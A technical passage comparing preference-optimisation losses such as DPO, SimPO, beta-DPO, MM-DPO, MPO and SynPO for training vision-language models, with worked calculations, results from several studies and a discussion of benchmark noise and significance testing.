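The log-ratio gap $m$ is $10-(-5)=15$. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(1.5)\approx0.20$, down from 0.69 at the start of training. The implied probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 82%, and the pair's weight in the update has dropped from 0.050 to 0.018, so by this measure the model has largely learnt the pair.

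With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the values Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B Base, SimPO gives the chosen answer a reward of $2\times(-0.9)=-1.8$ and the rejected answer $2\times(-0.7)=-1.4$. The rejected answer is therefore ahead by 0.4, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(-0.4-1)\approx1.62$. Before training, the loss would have been 1.78, so the training that removed most of the DPO loss reduced the SimPO loss by only 9%.

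Changing DPO into SimPO one step at a time shows where the disagreement comes from.

| Loss | Input to the logistic function | Loss for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| DPO with length normalisation, $\beta=2$ | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| The same without the reference model | −0.4 | 0.91 |
| The same with $\gamma=1$ (SimPO) | −1.4 | 1.62 |

With length normalisation, the chosen answer still scores higher. Removing the reference model puts the rejected answer ahead, because the reference model scored it 0.30 higher per token and training has closed only a third of that gap. SimPO's target margin then raises the loss further.

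SimPO's target margin is reached when the chosen answer's average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by $\gamma/\beta=0.5$. If the two averages moved by equal amounts to get there, the answers' total log-probabilities would be −110 and −105. DPO's gap would then be 120, and at $\beta=0.1$ the pair's weight would be below one millionth, so DPO would have practically stopped learning from the pair long before SimPO's target was met.

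### β-DPO, MM-DPO and MPO on the same pair

The β-DPO calculation again uses $\beta_0=0.1$, $\alpha=0.6$ and $M_0=0.5$. Wu and colleagues tested $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2.0 and found that performance typically peaked between 0.6 and 1.0. The pair's own margin is $M=0.1\times15=1.5$, so the per-pair rule would set β to 0.16.

Under the batch rule, if the batch's average margin is 0.8, β is 0.118 and the pair's loss is 0.16. If the average is 0.2, β is 0.082 and the loss is 0.26. The pair's gradient weight hardly changes, from 0.017 in the first batch to 0.019 in the second. The filter would probably keep the pair in either batch. If margins have a standard deviation of 1, the pair's sampling weight is 61% of that of a pair exactly at $M_0$.

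MM-DPO also needs a score margin from its reward model, which can't be computed from the log-probabilities in the table. With an assumed margin of 2 and Zhang and colleagues' default settings, β is 0.132, the preference loss is 0.13 and the weight is 0.016. These figures exclude the SFT loss they added, because its weight varied with the model.

The MPO calculation uses $\beta=0.1$ and loss weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 1. It sets the BCO threshold $\delta$ at 0.25, the midpoint of the implicit rewards 1.0 and −0.5, which Jung and colleagues found to be the best value for a single pair. Any threshold between the two rewards gives a BCO loss between 0.77 and 0.89, so the choice matters little here.

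| MPO term | Loss | Contribution after weighting | Weight on the chosen answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.201 | 0.161 | 0.0146 |
| BCO | 0.774 | 0.155 | 0.0064 |
| SFT | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.0050 |
| Total | – | 1.216 | 0.0260 |

The SFT term makes up 74% of the loss but only 19% of the weight on the chosen answer. A plot of the total MPO loss would therefore mostly show how well the model reproduces the chosen answers, even when the other two terms have more effect on the update. Plotting the three terms separately avoids this problem.

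### The gradient per token

The next table gives the weight each loss puts on raising the log-probability of a token in the chosen answer and on lowering it for a token in the rejected answer. The β-DPO weights are for the batch with $\beta=0.118$, and the MM-DPO weights omit its SFT loss.

| Method | Loss at the start | Loss now | Weight per chosen token | Weight per rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
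| DPO | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| β-DPO | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| MM-DPO | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| SimPO | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| MPO | 1.78 | 1.22 | 0.026 | 0.021 |

The losses are on different scales, so MPO's 1.22 can't be compared with DPO's 0.20, but the two weights within a row are comparable. DPO weights all 300 tokens equally, so the chosen answer, which is twice as long, gets twice the total weight of the rejected one. SimPO gives both answers the same total weight, so each token of the rejected answer counts twice as much as a token of the chosen one. MPO's SFT term shifts the weighting slightly towards the chosen answer.

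Length normalisation also changes the relative weight of pairs. A second pair might have the same per-token averages but a tenth of the length, with 20 tokens in the chosen answer and 10 in the rejected one.

| | Long pair | Short pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| DPO weight per chosen token | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| DPO weight summed over the chosen answer | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| SimPO loss | 1.62 | 1.62 |
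| SimPO weight per chosen token | 0.008 | 0.080 |
| SimPO weight summed over the chosen answer | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Under SimPO, the two pairs have equal total weight, so a token in the short pair counts ten times as much as one in the long pair. Under DPO, the long pair has ten times the total weight at the start of training but only about four times as much at this point, because its gap has grown faster. Meng and colleagues warn that long answers dominate DPO training. By this calculation, the imbalance is greatest early in training and shrinks as the model separates the long pairs.

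Measurements in the SimPO paper suggest that length normalisation affects the trained model. The rank correlation between the length of held-out answers and the model's average log-probability for them was 0.59 after DPO and 0.34 after SimPO, which was close to the value before preference training. Without length normalisation, SimPO raised it to 0.82, and the trained model tended to rank pairs wrongly when the chosen answer was the shorter one. The correlation does not directly predict how much a model writes, because DPO's answers were often no longer than SimPO's.

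How much SimPO's length normalization matters for a VLM depends on the data. Wang and colleagues report that in MMPR, the MPO data set, pairs sorted by correctness average 300 tokens for the chosen answer and 351 for the rejected one. At those averages, SimPO would give a chosen token only 1.17 times the weight of a rejected one. Answer lengths vary much more in MM-RLHF. Of its 23,763 image questions, 12,063 are short-answer questions, for which GPT-4o wrote fewer than 128 characters, and another 2,125 are multiple choice. SimPO would give a pair of one-letter answers as much total weight as a pair of long descriptions with the same reward difference.

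SimPO also treats shared openings differently. In MMPR's open-ended pairs, the rejected answer starts with the first half of the chosen one. These shared tokens cancel in DPO, but in SimPO each one receives a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}$$

which is zero only if the two answers have the same length. The chosen answers in these pairs average 211 tokens and the rejected ones 171. For a pair with those lengths, the expression is negative, so SimPO would lower the probability of the shared opening, with about 23% of the strength with which it raises the rest of the chosen answer. That opening was written with the image in view and nothing in the pair marks it as wrong. In MPO, the SFT term raises its probability instead. This is a consequence of the formulas, and an experiment would have to show whether it harms a VLM in practice.

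### When a higher β strengthens an update

β-DPO and MM-DPO both raise β when a margin is large, β-DPO to make updates more cautious and MM-DPO to make them stronger. The formula for a pair's weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, shows how the same change can do either.

Write $z=\beta m$ and differentiate the weight with respect to β, with the gap $m$ held constant:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta}\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)=\sigma(-z)\,\big[1-z\,\sigma(z)\big]$$

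The factor $\sigma(-z)$ is always positive, so the bracket determines the sign. The bracket is zero when $z\,\sigma(z)=1$, or equivalently $z=1+e^{-z}$, which gives $z\approx1.28$. A higher β therefore strengthens the update when $\beta m$ is below 1.28 and weakens it when $\beta m$ is above 1.28. The turning point corresponds to an implied preference of about 78% for the chosen answer.

The table shows the effect of raising β from 0.1 to 0.132, the change that MM-DPO makes for a reward margin of 2.

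| Gap $m$ | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.132 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.073 | 0.104 | +42% |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.066 | +32% |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.045 | +19% |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.028 | +3% |
| 15 | 0.018 | 0.016 | −12% |
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.002 | −48% |

The two weights are equal at a gap of about 11. Below that gap, MM-DPO's higher β strengthens the update, as Zhang and colleagues intend, while above it the same β restrains the update, as Wu and colleagues describe. If the model still ranks the answers wrongly, so that $m$ is negative, a higher β always strengthens the update.

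The worked pair is just past the turning point. Its weight would peak at 0.0186 when $\beta=1.28/15\approx0.085$, compared with 0.0182 at $\beta=0.1$. Moderate changes in $\beta$ therefore make little difference to this pair now, though they would have mattered at the start of training.

The source of the margin determines when each method makes its adjustment. β-DPO takes its margin from the policy, so all margins are zero at the first step, and batches can differ in β only once the policy has begun to separate the pairs. If a pair's margin $M=\beta_0m$ is above 1.28, the pair is already past the turning point at the base value, and raising β makes its update weaker. Smaller margins can also raise β, but then the update becomes stronger.

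MM-DPO's margin comes from outside the policy and stays fixed. A pair with a reward margin of 2 has $\beta=0.132$ from the first step, when its gap is zero and the higher $\beta$ increases its weight the most. As training widens the gap, this increase shrinks and then becomes a decrease. The pair reaches a 95% implied preference at a gap of 22 instead of 29. The model therefore learns clear pairs sooner and stops learning from them sooner. Giving those pairs more influence throughout training would require multiplying the loss itself, as Uni-DPO's quality weight does.

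A large margin still means different things in the two methods. For Wu and colleagues, it indicates an easy pair from which the model has little left to learn, and for Zhang and colleagues, a trustworthy one. Both can be right, because the implicit margin describes the model's progress on a pair and the reward-model margin describes the answers, so the model may not yet have learnt a trustworthy pair.

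Over a whole training run, a higher β usually keeps the model closer to the reference model. Meng and colleagues saw this on held-out chosen answers when they trained Mistral-7B Base at several values of β, and the effect was stronger for DPO than for SimPO. This fits the idea that a higher β makes the gradient fade at a smaller gap.

The optimiser is another reason a larger β may not mean a larger step. Wu and colleagues and Meng and colleagues trained with Adam, which, like RMSprop, largely cancels a constant factor common to all pairs. If every pair in MM-DPO had a reward margin of 2, Adam would cancel most of the initial 32% increase, but the gradient would still fade earlier.

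Adam's rescaling preserves the relative weights of pairs within a batch. In MM-DPO, at a gap of zero, a pair with a reward margin of 2 therefore keeps 1.32 times the weight of a pair with a margin of zero. β-DPO also changes relative weights within a batch, even though all pairs share one β. A pair with a gap of zero has 2.7 times the weight of the worked pair at $\beta=0.1$ and 3.4 times at $\beta=0.118$, so raising β for the batch shifts the update towards pairs that the model has not yet separated. In MPO, Adam also preserves the balance between the preference terms and the SFT term, because the three gradients are added before it rescales them.

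### Design choices and their costs

MM-DPO takes the most work of the four to set up from scratch. Zhang and colleagues report that annotators needed more than eight minutes on average for a long-answer image question, although an appendix gives six. At those rates, annotating the 9,575 such questions in the data set took roughly 960 to 1,280 hours. A team that reuses the reward model avoids the annotation but still has to run the model on every answer.

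MPO's two extra terms reuse the log-probabilities that DPO already calculates, so they add little computation to a training step. Generating the answers takes more computation. Using M3CoT as an example, Wang and colleagues report 571 generated tokens per pair, compared with 993 for RLAIF-V, an earlier pipeline that splits each answer into claims and checks them separately.

SimPO needs the fewest computing resources, but it is unclear whether a VLM can be trained well without a reference model. In the M3CoT ablation, models trained with TR-DPO, which keeps updating the reference model, did much worse with chain-of-thought answers than with direct ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that the reference model should stay frozen, but they did not test SimPO.

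| | DPO | β-DPO | MM-DPO | SimPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets β | Fixed by the user | Average implicit margin of the batch | Reward-model margin of each pair | Fixed by the user | Fixed by the user |
| Target margin in the loss | None | None | None | Fixed γ for all pairs | None, but BCO compares each reward with a moving threshold |
| Treatment of length | Sum over tokens | Sum over tokens | Sum over tokens in the preference loss | Average over tokens | Sum in the DPO and BCO terms, average in the SFT term |
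| Reference model | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen | None | Frozen |
| Added terms or steps | None | Filter that drops 20% of each batch | SFT loss with a tuned weight | None | BCO and SFT losses |
| Cost compared with DPO | – | Almost the same | Reward model to train or obtain, then run on every answer | About 20% less time and 10% less memory than an ordinary DPO implementation | Slightly more computation per step |

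## Comparisons on the same data, and how large a gain they can detect

The worked example shows how each loss treats a pair. Finding out which loss trains the best VLM requires training the same model on the same pairs with each one. The InternVL team did this for ten losses on M3CoT, and MM-RLHF compared MM-DPO with DPO on a fifth of its data, but neither comparison included SimPO. Two other studies tested SimPO and got opposite results.

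### Seven losses on video captions

*SynPO* (Dang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared seven preference losses, including its own SynPO loss, on detailed video captioning, where a model describes the objects, actions and camera movement in a clip.

The pairs came from more than 10,000 videos in ShareGPT4Video, an existing collection. A VLM wrote ten captions for each video, and a text model scored every caption for fluency, for consistency with the other nine, and for agreement with separate captions of short segments of the same video. The highest- and lowest-scoring captions formed the pair. AuroraCap, a video-captioning VLM, was then trained with each loss for up to five epochs, and the checkpoint that did best on validation data was kept.

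Three of the methods compared here have not been introduced yet. KTO trains on single answers labelled good or bad. CPO drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT loss. DPOP adds a penalty to DPO's loss when the chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference model.

In the table, VDC is the average of five scores for different aspects of a caption, calculated from the published figures. A language model assigns both the VDC and VDD scores. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people, here on the VATEX video collection. The second column gives the number of combinations of settings in each loss's search grid.

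| Method | Settings in the grid | VDC | VDD | VATEX, CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraCap before training | – | 1.55 | 2.00 | 38.4 |
| SFT | – | 1.73 | 2.18 | 39.2 |
| DPO | 3 | 1.73 | 2.23 | 39.6 |
| CPO | 3 | 1.73 | 2.25 | 40.8 |
| IPO | 4 | 1.74 | 2.21 | 39.8 |
| SimPO | 12 | 1.76 | 2.26 | 40.2 |
| KTO | 3 | 1.78 | 2.27 | 40.1 |
| DPOP | 16 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 41.1 |
| SynPO | 9 | 1.91 | 2.43 | 42.5 |

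SFT accounts for nearly all of DPO's gain on VDC. SimPO beats DPO on eight of the ten individual scores in the paper, but by small margins. It leads by 0.03 on VDC, and most of that lead comes from descriptions of camera movement.

Dang and colleagues also trained AuroraCap with DPO on pairs from two other video collections, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary with the training videos. The three DPO models score 1.73, 1.72 and 1.75 on VDC, so SimPO's lead over DPO is about as large as the differences among them.

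SynPO's lead over DPO is 0.18 and looks much more stable, ranging from 0.15 to 0.18 across all five comparisons. These include two other VLMs, LLaVA1.6-7B-video and InternVL2-8B. The published comparison for those two covers only SFT, DPO and SynPO, so the evidence on SimPO comes from one VLM and one set of pairs.

### How SynPO's loss works

SynPO replaces log-probabilities with probabilities. Let $g(y)$ be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which is the exponential of its average log-probability, and let $a(y)$ be their ordinary mean. The loss for one pair is

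$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SynPO}}=-\sigma\big(\alpha\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]\big)-\lambda\,a(y_w)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how sharply the loss changes with the difference between the answers. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer's tokens probable. Dang and colleagues call this weight β, but it is unrelated to DPO's temperature. Like SimPO's loss, this one averages over tokens and needs no reference model.

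The change affects how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected answer. In DPO, the same weight multiplies the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. But the gradient of a token's log-probability tends to grow as the token becomes less likely, so the rejected answer can dominate the update as its probability falls. Dang and colleagues observed this in their DPO runs, along with falling implicit rewards for both answers.

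SynPO's preference term weights each answer by $g(y)$, which shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. In the chart example, the chosen and rejected answers have average log-probabilities of −0.90 and −0.70, so $g$ is 0.41 and 0.50. If the rejected answer's average fell to −3, its weight would be 0.05, about an eighth of the chosen answer's. SimPO would still weight the two equally.

SynPO also omits the logarithm around $\sigma$, so its gradient shrinks when the model ranks a pair either very well or very badly. In DPO, the weight on a misranked pair keeps growing towards β as the ranking gets worse. SynPO's smaller gradient on badly misranked pairs may protect the model from wrong labels, but it could also make the model learn too little from difficult pairs.

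Dang and colleagues also argue that DPO's derivation is unsound, because the reward model is trainable in one step of reinforcement learning from human feedback and fixed in the next. But the derivation doesn't require training the reward model and the policy at once. It only uses the fact that each reward function has a known optimal policy. Their gradient measurements support SynPO better than this argument does.

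DPOP's results fit those measurements. DPOP directly penalises a fall in the chosen answer's probability, and it is the strongest competing method on VDC, VDD and VATEX. For video captions, preventing that fall may matter more than SimPO's length normalisation or margin.

An ablation of SynPO is harder to interpret. Replacing $a(y_w)$ in the last term with the average log-probability lowered the VDC score by 0.02. In another version, which used ordinary means in the preference term, the same replacement lowered it by 0.11. The two terms may interact, or one of the runs may have gone badly. Each version has only one published result, so we can't distinguish between these explanations.

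### Unequal tuning

The grid search in the SynPO paper covered β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO. It covered β values of 2.0 and 2.5 and six γ values from 0.3 to 1.6 for SimPO, and three values for each of SynPO's two settings.

A larger grid tends to raise the best score even if none of its settings is better than the others. Suppose all settings are equally good and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of three runs can then be expected to score 0.85 points above the average, the best of nine 1.49 and the best of twelve 1.63. Choosing on separate validation data removes the part of this luck that comes from the test questions, but not the part that comes from a training run happening to go well.

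DPO's grid also stops at 0.1, but higher values reduced hallucinations on AMBER in the DA-DPO experiments, so the best value may lie outside the grid.

The learning rate may also suit SynPO better than its rivals. Dang and colleagues used $5\times10^{-6}$ for every loss, although they argue that DPO and its variants need low learning rates to remain stable. A fairer test would give each loss the same number of training runs and include several learning rates in each search.

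In the paper's text results on AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled scores for DPO and SimPO match those that Meng and colleagues published in 2024 to the decimal on all four models, so they were almost certainly copied. SynPO's lead of 1.4 to 5.8 points over SimPO may therefore partly come from differences in the training set-up.

### An independent test of SimPO

In *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025) tried several existing methods on one set of preference pairs to make Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM, a better tutor for school science. They did not propose a loss of their own.

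Two other VLMs, InternVL2 and CogVLM2, wrote explanations for about 6,200 illustrated questions from ScienceQA. GPT-4o, acting as a pupil, chose the better explanation in each pair. After the tutor had been trained for three epochs, GPT-4o scored its explanations for about 2,000 test questions on a scale of 1 to 5, based on clear language, logical steps and encouragement to think.

| Method | Average rating |
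|---|---|
| Before training | 1.68 |
| SimPO | 2.98 |
| DPO | 3.08 |
| SFT | 3.19 |
| ORPO | 3.35 |

DPO beat SimPO by 0.10, whereas SimPO did better in the video experiment. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, the difference between two averages over 2,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.03. The choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but variation between training runs might.

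Liu and colleagues used default settings for every method. This kept tuning effort equal but probably put SimPO at a disadvantage, because its best settings vary widely between models. The test shows what a user might get from SimPO without tuning, but provides little evidence of how well it performs when tuned.

ORPO, whose loss includes an SFT term, scored highest, while DPO and SimPO both scored below SFT. The starting model tutored poorly, while InternVL2 scored 4.44 on the same scale, so the model could gain a lot from copying good explanations. ORPO had done poorly on M3CoT, where the answers came from the model itself. How much an SFT term helps seems to depend on how much better the chosen answers are than what the model already writes.

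GPT-4o also chose the training pairs and graded the results, so all the trained models may have learnt its particular preferences. This affects the comparison with the untrained model more than the comparison between losses.

The study does not include β-DPO, MM-DPO or MPO. There appears to be no equivalent independent test of those three on a VLM, although the literature is large and one may exist. The closest is the Huawei team's test of a simplified MPO without the BCO term.

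### Removing length differences from the data

SimPO corrects for length in the loss. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) instead built pairs whose two answers have almost the same length and style, and trained on them with standard DPO at $\beta=0.1$.

The VaPR data set has 30,000 pairs, built from correct answers in the SFT data of LLaVA, an open VLM. GPT-4o rewrote each correct answer to include an error relevant to the question. For a photograph of four aircraft, the chosen answer is "There are four planes visible in the image", and the rejected answer changes "four" to "six". GPT-4o worked only from text, with separate instructions for colours, counting, spatial relations and other tasks. Annotators, some of whom co-wrote the paper, checked 500 pairs, with three people per pair, and judged that 97% contained a real error.

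The next table compares VaPR with four earlier data sets. The edit distance is the number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other.

| Data set | Average length difference, in tokens | Edit distance, in words |
|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 3 | 6 |
| RLAIF-V | 15 | 62 |
| POVID | 16 | 30 |
| HA-DPO | 18 | 49 |
| CSR | 27 | 97 |

Matching the lengths removes one way DPO can separate two answers without learning about the image. If training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.05, the total log-probability of a rejected answer 16 tokens longer than the chosen one drops by 0.8 more than the chosen answer's. If the rejected answer is only three tokens longer, the gap is 0.15. SimPO's length normalisation also matters little within a pair when the lengths match.

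### How DPO behaves on each data set

Wadhawan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VaPR and, for comparison, on POVID and SIMA to see how the data affect DPO. In POVID, GPT-4V wrote the rejected answers. For SIMA, the VLM answered each question twice, once with greedy decoding and once with sampling, and then chose the better answer itself.

They split DPO's log-ratio gap $m$ into a policy part and a reference part, $m=\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. Each part is the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's, under the policy for $\Delta_\theta$ and under the reference model for $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. They also tracked reward accuracy, the share of pairs for which $m$ is positive.

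$\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ was higher on POVID than on VaPR, so the reference model already assigned comparatively low probability to POVID's rejected answers. Reward accuracy quickly reached 100% on POVID, but rose more slowly on VaPR and stayed below 100%. Wadhawan and colleagues conclude that DPO probably exploits differences in length and style in POVID.

The rejected answer is longer in 76% of POVID's pairs, so a preference for shorter answers would rank only about that share correctly. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the rest must come from wording or content. GPT-4V's style is a plausible cue, but POVID's errors may also be easier to spot.

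With the SIMA method, about 20% of the pairs contained two identical answers, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ was close to zero, and reward accuracy stayed around 50%. In the DPO formula, every pair starts with the same weight, whatever its $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, and two identical answers give a gradient of exactly zero. The formula therefore doesn't support what Wadhawan and colleagues argue, which is that when $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is near zero, the reference model no longer restrains training and updates become overconfident. Identical pairs waste training time, and many of the other pairs probably had unreliable labels.

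Reward accuracy also doesn't measure whether the chosen answers became less likely, which may be a particular risk with near-identical pairs like VaPR's. Matching the answers' length and style might therefore reduce length and style bias but increase this risk.

### Results on VaPR, SIMA and POVID

The main comparison used 10,000 pairs each for VaPR and SIMA, built from the same questions, and 17,000 for POVID. The table gives the average over ten benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

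| Model | Before training | SIMA | POVID | VaPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.0 | 45.4 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 54.8 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.9 | 62.4 | 62.7 | 63.7 |

VaPR's average score was 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than POVID's on every model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, more than half of that lead came from LLaVA-Wild, where VaPR scored 74.4 and POVID 67.2. On the two Qwen models, VaPR raised the average, while SIMA and POVID lowered it.

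The choice of pairs therefore affected the results even though the loss was the same. But the data sets differ in more than length. POVID has different questions and a different mix of tasks, and SIMA's labels come from a small VLM judging its own answers. Wadhawan and colleagues also chose their learning rate for VaPR and used it for all three data sets. They trained for 50,000 steps on each. If a step means one pair, the model was trained on each VaPR pair five times and each POVID pair about three times.

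A cleaner test would keep VaPR's questions, chosen answers and errors, and only pad the rejected answers with harmless extra words. If DPO did worse on the padded version, length would be the cause. Training on both versions with SimPO as well would show whether length normalisation can prevent that drop.

In VaPR, SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered the LLaVA-Wild score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 101.4 to 80.2, while DPO on the full pairs left it at 101.5. The chosen answers came from an older model's training data and were probably worse than Qwen's own. MPO's SFT term would also pull the model towards these answers, so it could lower the score.

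The gains are smaller on newer models. With all 30,000 pairs, DPO raised the ten-benchmark average by 2.3 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B but by only 0.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026), in *S2H-DPO*, report even smaller changes for Qwen3-VL-2B on two single-image tests, from 53.42 to 53.62 and from 85.28 to 85.46. They trained on pairs designed for questions about several images, so their main aim on single-image tests was to avoid losses, but they describe these changes as steady gains.

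### The noise in a benchmark score

If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, and the questions are a random sample of those it could have faced, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

MMHal-Bench has 96 questions. At a hallucination rate of 40%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/96}=0.05$, or five percentage points. For MathVista, which has 1,000 questions, it is about 1.5 points.

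The difference between two models' scores is noisier than either score. If each model had answered its own random set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score. By the usual 95% criterion, the difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a difference | Difference needed |
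|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, at 40% | 96 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| MathVista, at 60% | 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

By this measure, MPO's gain of 8.7 points on MathVista over the original InternVL2-8B is about four standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to chance in the selection of questions. Chance could explain the drops of 1.4 and 2.0 points for the two smallest InternVL3 models. In the mDPO experiments, LLaVA-v1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 57% to 65% after standard DPO, but this increase is only slightly more than one standard error and so is weak evidence that DPO did harm.

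A benchmark would need about 18,000 questions like MathVista's to establish a one-point gain in this way. Most differences between DPO variants on VLMs are about one point.

### Paired tests

In practice, both models answer the same questions, and much of the noise is common to both. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, says nothing about which is better. Only the questions on which they disagree matter. If one model alone is right on $b$ questions and the other alone on $c$, the difference in their scores is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of approximately

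$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Suppose one model scores two points higher than another on 1,000 MathVista questions because it alone is right on 60 of them and the other model alone is right on 40. The paired standard error is $\sqrt{100}/1000$, or one point, so the difference just passes the 95% criterion. In the unpaired calculation, the same difference is less than one standard error. If the models disagreed on 300 questions, split 160 to 140, the two-point difference would not pass even with the paired calculation.

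Pairing helps less on a very small benchmark. If two models disagree on ten of MMHal-Bench's 96 questions, one model has to do better on nine of the ten, a difference of 8.3 points, for an exact test to reach the 95% level.

Wadhawan and colleagues used a test of this kind. They drew a random half of each benchmark's questions 1,000 times and compared the trained model with the original on each draw. They called a gain significant if the trained model won at least 95% of the draws. Of the 60 comparisons (six models on ten benchmarks), 30 met this threshold. If training had no effect, about three would meet it by chance.

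The size of a gain does not by itself show whether it is significant. Qwen2-VL-2B's gain of 4.9 points on LLaVA-Wild was not significant, but its gain of 0.4 points on SEED-Bench was. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gain of 1.2 points on MathVista was also significant. With 1,000 questions, this means the two models' scores must have differed on no more than about 50 of them.

However, they tested each model only against its own starting point. They did not apply the test to VaPR's lead over POVID or SIMA, though their argument about length and style depends on that comparison. The main tables in the other three studies give single scores without error bars.

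### Several training runs

A paired test treats the two trained models as fixed. It can show that one model is better than the other, but not that its loss is better, because a second run with the same loss would produce a somewhat different model. For example, the order of the training pairs would change, and any added weights might start from different random values.

*VAPR* gives a rough indication of the size of this effect. Wadhawan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on POVID and compared it with the version that POVID's developers released. The released model scored 70.1 on LLaVA-Wild and theirs scored 67.2. Over the ten benchmarks, the released model averaged 0.6 points higher. VaPR's lead over POVID shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.7 if the released model is the baseline. The two runs probably used different settings, so the gap isn't purely random, but it is as large as many of the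 gains reported for new losses.

Repeating the training with several random seeds would measure this variation. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points. Three runs per loss reduce it to 0.8, and eight reduce it to 0.5. Training a small VLM on 10,000 pairs takes fairly little compute, so repeated runs at that scale could give clearer evidence about a loss than one run on a much larger model. None of these four papers reports comparisons with repeated seeds.
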